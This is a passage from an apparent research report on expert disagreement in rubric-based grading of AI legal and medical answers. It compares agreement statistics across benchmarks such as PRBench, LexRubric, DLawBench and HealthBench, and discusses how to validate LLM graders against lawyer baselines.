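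"Reasonable" works the same way. A lifetime, worldwide ban on a receptionist is clearly unreasonable, while a six-month ban on approaching former customers is much easier to defend. A two-year, statewide ban on a sales manager who knew the statewide prices may lie in between. If so, on Hart's view, the law leaves room for choice, and the two lawyers have chosen differently without either making an error.

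The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected this account in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) and *Law's Empire* (1986), arguing that law consists of principles as well as rules. Here the relevant principles might be that people should keep their promises and should be free to earn a living. A judge should look for the interpretation that fits past statutes and decisions and best justifies them morally. Dworkin thought this method almost always favors one answer, even when lawyers cannot agree on it. In his view, one of the two lawyers is wrong about the statewide limit, although perhaps nobody can prove which.

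The main question is whether a legal claim can be true when no accepted procedure would establish it. Lawyers on both sides of a hard case argue as if the law already supports them, which favors Dworkin's view that such a claim can be true. A follower of Hart can reply that advocates have to argue this way, and that calling one side mistaken adds little if nothing could reveal the mistake.

California's history shows how the two views differ. Before the state's Supreme Court decided *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* in 2008, a lawyer could defend a narrow non-compete under an exception then in use for narrow restraints, as ECJ notes. A lawyer who did so today would be wrong on either view. Hart could say that the court settled an open question, while Dworkin would say that, if the court was right, the earlier lawyers had misread the statute. The legislature adopted something like Dworkin's description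 in its 2024 amendment, which declares that it does not change existing law.

The choice between Hart and Dworkin affects what a majority mark means. If hard criteria have right answers, the majority's mark is evidence of the right answer, and its value depends on how reliable the lawyers are. With three lawyers who err independently, each with probability p of being right, the majority is right with probability

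**p³ + 3p²(1 − p)**

If each lawyer has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority of three is right 65 percent of the time. If a common misconception lowers each lawyer's chance to 40 percent, the majority is right only 35 percent of the time, and a researcher would do better to ask one lawyer. On Dworkin's view, it also makes sense for lawyers to explain their marks to one another before settling on a final one, because a good argument from the minority may reveal the error.

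On Hart's view, a majority mark on a borderline criterion shows which choice is more popular. If two lawyers mark the criterion met and a third marks it not met, a grader that agrees with the third has not made a mistake. Researchers who hold this view should keep all three marks and report that the grader agreed with one of the three lawyers. The previous section's estimates of lawyers' error rates assumed that every criterion has one right mark, so on Hart's view they do not apply to borderline criteria.

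Lawyers can apply many grading criteria without agreeing on the law. If they disagree about whether an answer mentions a five-mile limit, for example, they can settle it by rereading the answer. A study can therefore treat majority marks as the truth more safely for these criteria than for those about whether a legal conclusion is correct.

### Evidence on the causes

*Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024), a study of contract review, removed several sources of disagreement by design. The researchers, who work for Onit, which sells legal software, took ten real procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand. They gave reviewers the jurisdiction, the background of both parties and a checklist of standards. Reviewers decided whether the contract met each standard and located the relevant passage.

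The checklist fixed the client's priorities and reviewers were not judging anyone's advice, so style could have little effect, but the senior lawyers still differed. Martin and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.72 for senior lawyers, 0.77 for junior lawyers, 1.0 for outsourced reviewers and 0.92 for everyone together. They suggest that experienced lawyers approach issues in more varied ways and that juniors may have had more uniform training. Either interpretive judgment or carelessness could explain the seniors' result, and the study does not distinguish between them.

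Cronbach's alpha is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha. It measures whether raters' scores rise and fall together across items, so, like a rank correlation, it can reach 1 even if one lawyer always gives higher scores than another. It also depends on the number of raters. When every rater's scores are equally spread out,

**alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

where k is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. An alpha of 0.72 implies an average correlation of 0.46 if there were three senior lawyers, but only 0.20 if there were ten. The gap between 0.72 and 0.77 therefore means little unless the two groups were the same size, and the pooled 0.92 is high partly because pooling adds raters.

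An alpha of 1 on yes-or-no marks means that the reviewers agreed on every mark, but they can still be wrong. Martin and colleagues treated the senior lawyers' majority view as correct. By that standard, the outsourced reviewers found only 82 percent of the issues, despite agreeing with one another perfectly. They spent an average of 201 minutes on each contract, while the seniors spent 43. The extra time may have prevented slips, or a common procedure may have led the reviewers to miss the same issues. The seniors, whose majority view set the standard for the other groups, had the lowest alpha.

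Style and priorities had more room to matter in a Chinese benchmark by Dai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *LAiW*. Three "legal experts" compared texts from six models with reference texts and chose the better one each time, without knowing which model had written what. The experts were graduate students in criminal law from the research team, so the results may not carry over to practicing lawyers. In one task, models wrote the reasoning for a criminal judgment and the reference was the court's own reasoning. In the other, they answered legal questions from the public. Each task had 50 items. Averaged over the six models, the experts preferred the model's text this often:

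| Task | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court reasoning | 37% | 23% | 69% |
| Legal consultation | 54% | 65% | 43% |

Dai and colleagues describe A and B as similar and C as different, and they attribute the difference to a degree of subjectivity. On court reasoning, C preferred each of the six models to the court more often than A or B did. But A and B differed sharply on the model Fuzi-Mingcha, which A preferred to the court in 74 percent of comparisons and B in only 26 percent.

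On legal consultation, C preferred the models least often on average, so C was also not simply more generous to them. For court reasoning, the experts had to combine completeness, relevance and accuracy into one choice, and C may have weighted these differently, which could explain the reversal. The win rates alone cannot confirm this, because the experts recorded which text they preferred but not which quality decided their choice.

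The best evidence on priorities comes from the Stanford Legal Design Lab's work on legal help for the public. Legal aid lawyers, staff of courthouse self-help centers and administrators of legal help websites reviewed an initial set of 22 criteria. *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* lists the criteria that grew out of that set, including plain language, content specific to the user's jurisdiction, clear next steps, citations to law and a warning to consult a local lawyer.

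In later research, 21 legal professionals ranked quality criteria and 46 members of the public tested AI tools. *Measuring What Matters*, lab director Hagan's account of the work, reports that both groups gave citations a low priority. Hagan also found that too many warnings can discourage people from acting, but the lab notes that lawyers and regulators routinely call such warnings essential. If the model advises the sales manager to see a lawyer before she accepts the offer, one lawyer may consider that a strength and another an evasion.

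These findings show which criteria professionals considered important as a group, but not how often two of them disagreed. The same lawyer might also rank citations differently depending on the reader, since a partner checking a memo needs them and a tenant may never read them.

Having two examiners independently mark each bar or law-school essay would hold some causes of disagreement constant. A Texas bar essay on the manager's clause would fix the jurisdiction, and a shared marking guide would fix many of the points that earn credit. The gap between the two marks would still combine the effects of interpretation, style and carelessness, so researchers couldn't tell from the marks alone why the examiners disagreed, only by how much.

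None of the contract-review, LAiW and Stanford studies measured how much each cause contributes to the disagreement. To measure this, researchers could write several versions of the same task, with and without the state's name and with broad or specific criteria, and assign them to lawyers at random. If lawyers disagreed on 30 percent of marks without the state's name and on 22 percent with it, the missing jurisdiction would account for 8 percentage points. They could also ask each lawyer to mark some answers again a month later to measure how much of the disagreement comes from lawyers being inconsistent with their own earlier marks. Studies of physicians' marks have separated the sources of disagreement in a similar way.

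Recording lawyers' reasons would help with cases the experiment can't separate. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI & Access to Justice Initiative* describes a "rating game" in which justice professionals rate answers and explain their ratings aloud as they go. If two lawyers mark the manager's answer differently, a recording could show that one of them was thinking of California.

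## Do lawyers disagree more than physicians?

*LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) and *AIReg-Bench* (2025) cover only law, so they can't show that lawyers disagree more than physicians. People often explain low agreement in legal grading by saying that lawyers disagree more than other professionals. They usually compare lawyers with physicians, on the idea that facts settle medical questions while legal questions have arguments on both sides. *LegalBench2* starts from a similar premise about law, that experts may reasonably disagree about which of two responses is better. In *AIReg-Bench*, three legal experts reviewed each text for compliance with the EU's AI Act and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651, which the paper attributes to the likely subjectivity of legal judgments.

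Physicians also disagree in their ordinary work. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites an earlier finding that pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3 percent concordance, but only 48 percent on borderline cases. It also cites field trials of the US psychiatric manual, in which the kappa for major depression was 0.28.

### What a fair comparison needs

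Researchers can compare agreement among lawyers with agreement among physicians only if both groups mark the same kind of unit. Two people agree more easily on whether an answer mentions a deadline than on what grade it deserves, so a study of lawyers grading essays is not comparable to a study of physicians checking single criteria. Researchers must also use the same statistic for both groups, because raw agreement is usually much higher than kappa on the same marks.

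When comparing agreement among lawyers with agreement among physicians, the share of criteria met should also be similar in both groups, because raters often agree by chance when most marks are the same. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged most answers from two small models incorrect. Their raw agreement on these answers was high, but their agreement corrected for chance was lower.

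Finally, the raters should be alike in everything but their profession. If the legal raters are students and the medical raters have practiced for ten years, a difference in how much each group disagrees among themselves may come from experience.

Many studies report either kappa or macro F1, and a simple formula connects the two. When both raters mark the same share of criteria as met,

**macro F1 = (1 + kappa) ÷ 2**

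If their shares differ, macro F1 is lower than this. A kappa of 0.60 therefore corresponds to a macro F1 of at most 0.80.

### Physicians marking single criteria

HealthBench is a benchmark of health conversations that Arora and colleagues built at OpenAI in 2025. To validate its grader, GPT-4.1, 186 physicians made 60,896 marks, each on whether one answer met one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas reanalyzed the marks and found that exactly two physicians had marked the same criterion on the same answer in 94.1 percent of cases, and that physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of all cases. Macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across conversation themes, and the grader reached 0.709 against the physicians.

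In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), two groups of Chinese physicians marked the same answers. Eleven models each answered 250 clinical questions, and each question had a rubric of 30 criteria, which gives 82,500 pairs of marks. The table compares the results with HealthBench's. Both kappas and the share of differing marks in ClinConsensus are estimates from the published figures.

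| | HealthBench | ClinConsensus |
|---|---|---|
| Raters compared | Individual physicians | Two groups of physicians |
| Criteria marked "met" | 77% | 51% and 54% |
| Marks that differ | 22.5% | about 23% |
| Cohen's kappa | about 0.37 | about 0.54 |
| Macro F1 | 0.57 to 0.73 by theme | 0.71 to 0.84 by model, average 0.77 |

Physicians disagreed about equally often in HealthBench and ClinConsensus. Kappa and macro F1 are much higher in ClinConsensus mainly because its marks are split almost evenly between met and not met. A legal benchmark with evenly split marks would also have higher kappa and macro F1 than HealthBench, even if its lawyers disagreed as often as HealthBench's physicians.

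ClinConsensus has a weakness as a baseline because it compares groups rather than individuals. One group had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents (doctors still in specialist training). The other had 45, all fully qualified specialists. This difference in seniority may have lowered agreement. Both groups used checkers alongside the physicians who did the marking, and if the checkers corrected mistakes, they raised agreement.

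Agreement among physicians also varied by model, from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5's answers to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2's. Different physicians marked different models' answers, so part of this gap may come from the raters. But Zheng and colleagues found that low agreement often involved plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who should not take a drug. Lawyers have the same difficulty grading a memo that makes a required point without using the criterion's words.

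### Where physicians' disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas also measured how much of the variation in HealthBench's marks came from differences between physicians and how much from differences between criteria. They counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and fitted this model:

**mark = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + remainder**

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
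|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician effect measures how lenient each physician is. Its variance is 0.0043, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.066, so a physician one standard deviation more lenient than average marks criteria as met about 6.6 percentage points more often. The criterion effect is larger because some criteria are much easier to meet than others.

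Borgohain and Mariathas call the remainder "case-level", where a case is one criterion applied to one answer, but their model has no separate term for the case. The remainder therefore includes real differences between answers. For example, if one answer tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another does not, the marks can vary even when two physicians agree completely on both answers.

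The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of how much of the remainder is disagreement. When two physicians mark the same case, the variance between their marks is on average half the rate at which they disagree. They disagree 22 percent of the time, so this variance is 0.11, or about 61 percent of the total variance of 0.18. Leniency accounts for 2.4 of those 61 points. The other 59 or so are disagreement specific to the case, including physicians' inconsistency with themselves, which cannot be separated out because no physician marked the same case twice. The other 23 points of the remainder are differences between answers that physicians agree on.

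Some of the questions carried labels from a separate group decision by physicians about what kind of uncertainty they involved. The results do not fit the idea that experts disagree because their field has open questions:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

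Physicians disagreed no more often on questions that medicine cannot answer than on questions without any uncertainty. This may be because a criterion can require an answer to admit uncertainty, and two physicians can agree that the answer did so even if they would treat the patient differently. Consistent with this, physicians disagreed least on criteria about hedging (19.2 percent).

Physicians, on the other hand, split about twice as often when information was missing. The legal equivalent is a question that asks about a non-compete clause without naming the state. Even so, these labels explain only about 3 percent of the variation in whether physicians split. Medical specialty also explains little, since none of 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties showed a reliable difference.

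### How the task changes physicians' agreement

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) collects 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to answers by clinicians and models in seven studies. The scores are on scales, so they can't be compared with marks on single criteria, but they show how much agreement can vary within one profession. The kappa in this table is weighted, so larger gaps between scores count as greater disagreement.

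| Task | Scale | Scores count as agreeing if they are within | Agreement between physicians | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing a patient | varies by question | 10% of the maximum | 95% | 0.90 |
| Diagnosing published hospital cases | 0 to 5 | 1 point | 92% | 0.68 |
| Diagnosing emergency patients | 0 to 5 | 1 point | 88% | 0.66 |
| Writing a consultation note | 0 to 10 | 10% of the maximum | 77% | 0.83 |
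| Explaining a diagnosis | 0 to 19 | 10% of the maximum | 67% | 0.92 |

Physicians agreed least often on explaining a diagnosis, yet that task has the highest kappa. The 10 percent tolerance explains part of this. On a 19-point scale, it is less than two points, so scores of 12 and 14 count as a disagreement. Weighted kappa treats the same gap as small if the answers' scores are widely spread. The two diagnosis tasks have a generous tolerance of one point, a fifth of the scale, and the lowest kappas.

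Both figures are accurate, so a writer could cite the 95 percent to argue that physicians agree more than lawyers, or the 67 percent to argue the opposite.

Physicians also disagree about style. In *MATRI* (2026), a study of a maternal-health assistant, three medical professionals rated answers on a three-point scale. They agreed less on communication quality, which covers tone, clarity and whether an answer is alarming (weighted kappa 0.14), than on correctness (0.45).

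### Law and medicine in the same study

The first version of APEX, the Mercor benchmark, covers both professions. Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)*, collected experts' marks on the answers of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for all 5,818 criteria in the benchmark. Three language models graded the same answers, and the majority decided the panel's mark. The paper reports this agreement between graders and experts:

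| Profession | Tasks | Criteria | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 50 | 1,387 | 84.3% |
| Medicine | 50 | 1,810 | 85.7% |
| Investment banking | 50 | 1,016 | 88.0% |
| Management consulting | 50 | 1,605 | 94.5% |

Law comes last, as the claim predicts, but only 1.4 percentage points behind medicine. If every mark were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for this gap would be about −1.1 to 3.9 points. But marks on the same task are correlated, and with the correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier in this report, the interval widens to about −3.6 to 6.4 points. The results therefore don't establish whether law truly ranks below medicine. The ten-point gap between law and consulting is much too large to be explained by sampling error of this kind.

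Even a reliable gap would not show that lawyers disagree with one another more than physicians do, because the published figures measure how often people agree with graders. Suppose lawyers err on 4 percent of criteria and the panel errs on 12.7 percent in law, while physicians err on 6 percent and the panel on 9.4 percent in medicine. If all errors are independent, the panel agrees with lawyers on 84.3 percent of criteria and with physicians on 85.7 percent, the same as the published figures. But two lawyers would agree with each other on 92 percent of criteria, and two physicians on 89 percent.

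The choice of grader can move such figures by more than 1.4 points. Zheng and colleagues compared three graders with the same physicians' marks, and the graders' average macro F1 ranged from 0.759 to 0.826.

Fennelly and colleagues did not have reviewers check the experts' marks, and they warn that these marks are more likely to contain errors than the rest of their data. They offer four possible explanations for the differences between professions: the models may reason better in some fields, the wording of the criteria may cause errors, some fields may have more complex criteria, and the experts may have made mistakes. Any of these could be true even if lawyers' judgments vary no more than physicians' do. The experts may also differ in experience, since the lawyers who wrote tasks for the benchmark had practiced for 5 years on average and the physicians for 8.8.

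Agreement between graders and experts varies far more among medical studies than it does between law and medicine in APEX. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which agreement ranged from 66 to 96 percent, with a median of 83. One grader agreed with at least one expert on 83 percent of items, but with the majority on only 51 percent. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), a grader agreed with three experts on an average of 80.1 percent of criteria, below the APEX figure for law.

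### Comparing separate studies

PRBench, the law and finance benchmark, suggests the opposite. It reports a macro F1 of 0.813 for agreement between its experts and says this exceeds the agreement reported in earlier work, meaning HealthBench. It also reports a kappa of 0.589, which allows a macro F1 of at most 0.795 on the same marks, so the two figures can't both come from a single pooled table. Both 0.813 and 0.795 are above HealthBench's range of 0.57 to 0.73.

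This doesn't show that lawyers agree more than physicians, partly because the rubrics are so different. PRBench's experts wrote criteria for one task at a time and had to make them objective enough for most readers to agree on. HealthBench's physicians applied 34 general criteria to thousands of answers. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify these criteria, and by majority vote about 70 percent were normative, meaning that they called for a value judgment. (The models themselves agreed only moderately.)

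The share of criteria met could also affect the comparison. PRBench's kappa of 0.589 corresponds to disagreement on about 21 percent of criteria if half are met, and on about 15 percent if 77 percent are met, as in HealthBench. If half are met, PRBench's experts would disagree nearly as often as HealthBench's physicians.

ClinConsensus is a closer match, because physicians wrote many of its criteria for individual clinical questions. Its kappa of about 0.54 is much closer to PRBench's 0.589 than to the 0.37 of HealthBench, the other medical benchmark.

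The remaining difference could go in either direction, because PRBench pools law with finance. Suppose each field supplied half of PRBench's marks, and the same share of marks were "met" in both. If the kappa among finance experts were 0.70, the kappa among lawyers would be only about 0.48, below that of the Chinese physicians. If it were 0.50 among finance experts, it would be 0.68 among lawyers. APEX gives some reason to expect higher agreement in finance, since graders matched bankers more often than they matched lawyers, but this is again agreement with graders rather than among experts.

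Results within law also vary. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) describes agreement as excellent among human experts who compared models' reasoning with descriptions of specific legal issues. *AIReg-Bench* calls its alpha of 0.651 moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Its six experts included law students and graduates as well as qualified lawyers, so the difference may reflect the raters as well as the task.

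The evidence so far neither supports nor refutes the claim that lawyers disagree more than physicians. The only comparison within a single study is too imprecise and measures the wrong kind of agreement. Lawyers agreed more in PRBench than physicians did in HealthBench, but the reasons may have nothing to do with law. The studies do support the conclusion that agreement in both professions depends heavily on the task, the rubric and the statistic. A developer whose grader agrees poorly with lawyers should therefore look for vague criteria and missing facts before attributing the problem to the legal profession.

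### A study that could settle it

A direct test would have lawyers and physicians mark answers under the same rules. Recruiting them seems feasible, since the experts behind *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark covering several professions, hold 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licenses.

The rubrics in both fields would follow the same instructions. Researchers would sort the criteria into types, such as "states a particular fact" and "explains clearly", and compare lawyers with physicians within each type. Otherwise, a profession could appear to disagree more only because its rubrics contain more criteria about style. They would also run a small pilot round of marking to help them choose answers so that about half the criteria are met in each field.

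At least two licensed practitioners who did not write the rubric would mark each answer independently. They would work in the field the question concerns and have practiced for a similar number of years. The study would need dozens of raters from each profession, because a result from three lawyers and three physicians might reflect differences between those six people rather than between the professions.

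The number of tasks a study needs depends on the smallest gap worth detecting. Suppose raters agree on about 78 percent of criteria, each task has one answer and 20 criteria, and the correlation within a task is 0.1. The study would then need about 160 tasks in each profession to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point gap in raw agreement. Detecting a gap of 1.4 points, the size of the one in APEX, would take about 2,000 tasks in each profession.

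Researchers could also test the usual explanation for the claim, which is that legal uncertainty carries over into grading. Before anyone marks the answers, a separate panel would label each question as clear, missing a fact, or open even to an expert who has all the facts. The explanation holds if lawyers split more often on open questions and physicians, as in HealthBench, do not.

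## Validating a grader one rubric criterion at a time

When lawyers and a grader mark an answer criterion by criterion, they all answer the same yes-or-no questions, so a researcher can see exactly which criteria they disagree on.

### How a study works

Researchers start by choosing tasks and answers. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) drew 50 tasks at random from its benchmark of Chinese legal questions and used answers from six models. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 40 simulated consultations based on Chinese and US court cases, ten for each of four kinds of client. The sample should include weak answers, because good ones contain few failures for the grader to miss.

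At least two lawyers then mark the same answers separately. They need the same instructions as the grader, because the wording of a criterion rarely settles how strict to be, and a lawyer without those instructions would apply her own rules. In LexRubric, for example, the grader must mark a criterion "not met" if the answer is too general or satisfies it only after several steps of inference. But it may accept an answer that omits the examples listed after "such as".

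Negative criteria also cause avoidable disagreement. If a criterion reads "provides clearly wrong or misleading legal information" and the answer is sound, the right mark is "not met", but a rater who is thinking about the answer's quality may mark it "met". Chen and colleagues devote several paragraphs of the grader's instructions to this problem and tell the grader each time whether the criterion is negative.

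The lawyers' marks provide the lawyer baseline, and researchers can then compare the grader with each lawyer. Suppose two lawyers and a grader mark 100 criteria:

| Marks | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Lawyers agree, grader gives the same mark | 70 |
| Lawyers agree, grader gives the opposite mark | 10 |
| Lawyers disagree | 20 |

The lawyer baseline is 80 percent. On each of the 20 disputed criteria, the grader has to agree with exactly one lawyer, because only two marks are possible. These criteria therefore add 10 points to its average agreement, whatever marks it gives:

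**average agreement with two lawyers = share on which all three agree + ½ × share on which the lawyers disagree**

In this example, the figure is 70 + 10, or 80 percent, the same as the baseline. A grader that matched the lawyers every time they agreed would reach only 90 percent.

Alternatively, the lawyers can settle the 20 disputed criteria, and the researchers can compare the grader's marks with the final ones. Agreement could then be from 70 to 90 percent, depending on how many of the disputed criteria the lawyers end up marking the same way as the grader.

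The last step is to choose a grader. If several candidates reach the baseline, researchers can choose the cheapest. If they have tried many models or versions of the instructions, they should test the chosen grader on new tasks, because the best of many results is likely to be partly due to luck.

### PRBench

Akyürek and colleagues used this design to choose the grader for PRBench, their law and finance benchmark. Two experts and each candidate grader marked GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 tasks. The researchers pooled the marks and averaged each grader's agreement with the two experts. The last column gives the highest macro F1 possible with each kappa, calculated with the formula in the previous section.

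| Rater | Kappa with experts | Macro F1 with experts | Highest possible macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 | 0.802 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 | 0.803 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 | 0.768 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 | 0.795 |

Measured by kappa, o4-mini agrees with an expert slightly better than a second expert does, but measured by macro F1 it agrees slightly less well. This reversal is probably not real because, as the previous section noted, the experts' macro F1 is too high to be consistent with their kappa, while the two figures are consistent for all three graders.

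The *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* page on Scale AI's Scale Labs website helps identify the odd figure. It reports that o4-mini agrees with experts 80.2 percent of the time and that two experts agree with each other 79.6 percent of the time. The page does not name the statistic, but raw agreement fits well, because the two kappas correspond to raw agreement of about 80.2 and 79.5 percent if about half the criteria are met.

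Macro F1 cannot exceed raw agreement on the same yes-or-no marks, so the experts' macro F1 should be at most 0.796, their raw agreement. The published 0.813 may be a mistake, or the researchers may have calculated it differently, for example by averaging over tasks. Without the 0.813 figure, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 match the agreement between experts on every measure.

PRBench rubrics have 17.6 criteria on average, so each rater made roughly 3,550 marks. With the within-task correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier, these carry about as much information as 800 independent marks. The margin of error is then about 2.8 percentage points for raw agreement and 0.055 for kappa. The 0.6-point gap between o4-mini and the experts is far smaller than this, so it is not evidence of a real difference. Claude Haiku 4.5's lower kappa is more likely to reflect one, especially since all the graders marked the same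 answers, which allows the gaps between them to be estimated more precisely than each grader's own figure.

If the percentages on the website are raw agreement, the formula above shows how often o4-mini contradicts both experts. The experts disagree with each other on 20.4 percent of criteria, which adds 10.2 points to o4-mini's average agreement with them. All three therefore agree on 70.0 percent of criteria, and o4-mini contradicts both experts on the remaining 9.6 percent, or about 340 marks. A third expert who agreed with each of them 79.6 percent of the time would contradict both on 10.2 percent. So o4-mini is no worse than another expert by this measure either, but it still gives the opposite mark on about one in eight of the criteria on which the experts agree, and those marks are the best place to look for its mistakes.

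Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheaper to run. They evaluated 20 models on 19,356 criteria three times, which required about 1.16 million marks, so even a small difference in price per mark added up.

The result supports that choice for PRBench as a whole, but less clearly for law. The researchers pooled legal and financial tasks and gave no separate figure for law, so a grader could match the experts overall but do worse in law. If the sample had the same mix as the benchmark, it contained about 46 legal tasks, and the margin of error for law alone would be about 4 points.

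The choice of answers also limits the result. GPT-5 and o4-mini both come from OpenAI, and if o4-mini was more lenient with GPT-5 than with Claude, the pooled figures would not show it. Scale Labs still names o4-mini as the grader for its leaderboard, which now includes much newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. The experts' marks on answers from 2025 don't show how well o4-mini grades the newer models' answers.

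Scale Labs also lists the experts' 93.9 percent endorsement of the criteria beside the two agreement rates, but that figure is not a baseline for the grader's 80.2 percent.

### LexRubric: a grader without a lawyer baseline

Chen and colleagues use Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, as the grader for LexRubric. Three legal experts independently marked the six models' answers to the 50 sampled tasks. With about 19 criteria per task, each expert made roughly 5,700 marks. On average, the grader agreed with an expert on 79.4 percent of criteria, with a kappa of 0.589.

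LexRubric reports a kappa of 0.589 between the grader and an expert, which happens to equal the kappa between two experts in PRBench. LexRubric gives no figure for agreement among its own experts. If they agreed with one another on 79 percent of criteria, the grader would be about as good as another expert, but if they agreed on 95 percent, it would be far worse. All three experts marked the answers, so their agreement could be calculated from the existing marks.

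Chen and colleagues may have paid their experts too little for careful marking. Each expert received about $1.50 per task for marking, compared with $44 to $74 for writing a reference answer and rubric. If every expert marked all six answers, $1.50 covered about 114 marks. Zhang and colleagues paid the experts who validated their graders $40 to $60 an hour, and at that rate $1.50 buys about two minutes of work. Pay is only a rough guide to time spent, but hurried experts would agree less with any grader and with one another.

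Chen and colleagues also compared how the experts and the grader ranked the six models. The grader put 90 percent of the 15 pairs of models in the same order as an expert did, so it reversed one or two pairs on average. The rank correlation was 0.886. This is reassuring for a benchmark meant mainly to rank models, but six is a small sample, and a reversed pair could involve two models with nearly equal scores.

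Agreement between different graders looks much higher. The researchers had GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5 grade the answers of all 18 models in the benchmark, and each ordered at least 98.7 percent of the 153 pairs of models the same way as Qwen3.6-27B. This was an easier test than the one with the experts, because the 18 models included several very weak ones that any grader would put at the bottom. The graders could also be making the same mistakes.

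The two graders differed more in their scores than in their rankings. Qwen3.6-27B gave Qwen3-Max's answers 74.4 percent of the available points and Kimi K2.6 gave them 64.6 percent, but both graders ranked Qwen3-Max third. A developer releasing only models that score above 70 percent would reach opposite decisions about Qwen3-Max depending on the grader.

### DLawBench: a panel of graders

In DLawBench, one model plays a lawyer who interviews a client, played by another model, and then writes a memo. The client describes the case as one of the parties saw it, which often differs from what the court found. In a dispute over performance pay, for example, a careful lawyer would check whether any contract or company policy supported the bonus before accepting the client's claim that the employer owes it.

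Legal experts wrote two sets of criteria for each case. Inquiry criteria require the model to ask particular questions during the interview, and issue criteria require the memo to address particular legal points. The grader is a panel of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its score is the median of the three models' scores, which works like a majority vote on a single criterion. If a panel model has the same developer as the model playing the lawyer, the panel excludes that model and averages the other two scores.

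To validate the panel, ten legal experts marked 422 criteria, with three experts assigned to each consultation.

| | Issue criteria | Inquiry criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Number of criteria | 193 | 229 |
| Panel agrees with the experts' majority | 96.9% | 94.3% |
| Two experts agree | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| Kappa, panel and experts | 0.848 | 0.848 |
| Kappa between experts | 0.753 | 0.792 |

Overall, the panel agreed with the expert majority on 95.5 percent of criteria, while pairs of experts agreed with each other on 89.4 percent. Comparing the panel with a majority favors the panel. If the experts' errors are independent, a fourth expert would agree with the majority on about 93.6 percent of criteria, which would reduce the panel's lead from 6 points to 2, or about eight criteria.

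Zhang and colleagues describe the kappas as means, which suggests that they compared the panel with individual experts. This is a fairer comparison, and the panel still does better, possibly because it combines three graders and two can outvote a mistake by the third. The graders often disagreed, so combining them makes a difference. Using the average instead of the median would have changed more than half of the inquiry and issue scores by over 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

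However, the sample is small. The 422 criteria come from only 40 consultations, but the panel's published confidence intervals are about as wide as they would be if every criterion were independent. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger.

### What moves the figures

The three studies report quite different levels of agreement:

| | PRBench | LexRubric | DLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Two experts | Three experts | Ten experts, three per consultation |
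| Jurisdiction | 114 countries and dependencies | China | China and the United States |
| Criteria marked per rater or panel | about 3,550 | about 5,700 | 422 |
| Lawyer baseline | 79.6%, kappa 0.589 | not reported | 89.4%, kappa 0.753 and 0.792 |
| Grader agreement | 80.2%, kappa 0.603 | 79.4%, kappa 0.589 | 95.5% with the majority, kappa 0.848 |

DLawBench's higher figures may be due to better graders, clearer criteria, or the way the experts marked. Zhang and colleagues describe their check as "slice verification against item-level panel verdicts". It is unclear from this description whether the experts marked the answers without seeing the panel's verdicts or looked at each verdict and decided whether to accept it.

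A lawyer who sees the grader's verdict may go along with it when the criterion is borderline. Suppose two lawyers and a grader make independent errors at the same rate, so that any two of them agree on 80 percent of criteria. If each lawyer sees the grader's marks first and adopts its mark in half of the cases where she would have disagreed, her agreement with the grader rises to 90 percent.

| | Lawyers mark blind | Lawyers see the grader's marks |
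|---|---|---|
| A lawyer and the grader agree | 80% | 90% |
| Two lawyers agree | 80% | 85% |

Both agreement figures rise, because the grader's marks draw the lawyers toward each other as well as toward the grader. But the grader's agreement with the lawyers rises twice as much, so it appears to outperform them by five points even though it is no more accurate than before. DLawBench has the same pattern, with a high baseline and an even higher figure for the panel. A more accurate panel would also produce this pattern, so the published results can't show which explanation is right.

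A study could measure whether seeing the grader's marks makes lawyers more likely to agree with them by showing the marks to a randomly chosen half of the lawyers and comparing the two groups' rates of agreement. *BenGER*, the benchmark of German case solutions, avoids this problem by using grades from blind reviewers as its reference. Checking the grader's verdicts is still worthwhile after the blind marking is finished, because it is faster than blind marking and helps researchers identify the kinds of mistakes the grader makes.

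#### Adjudication

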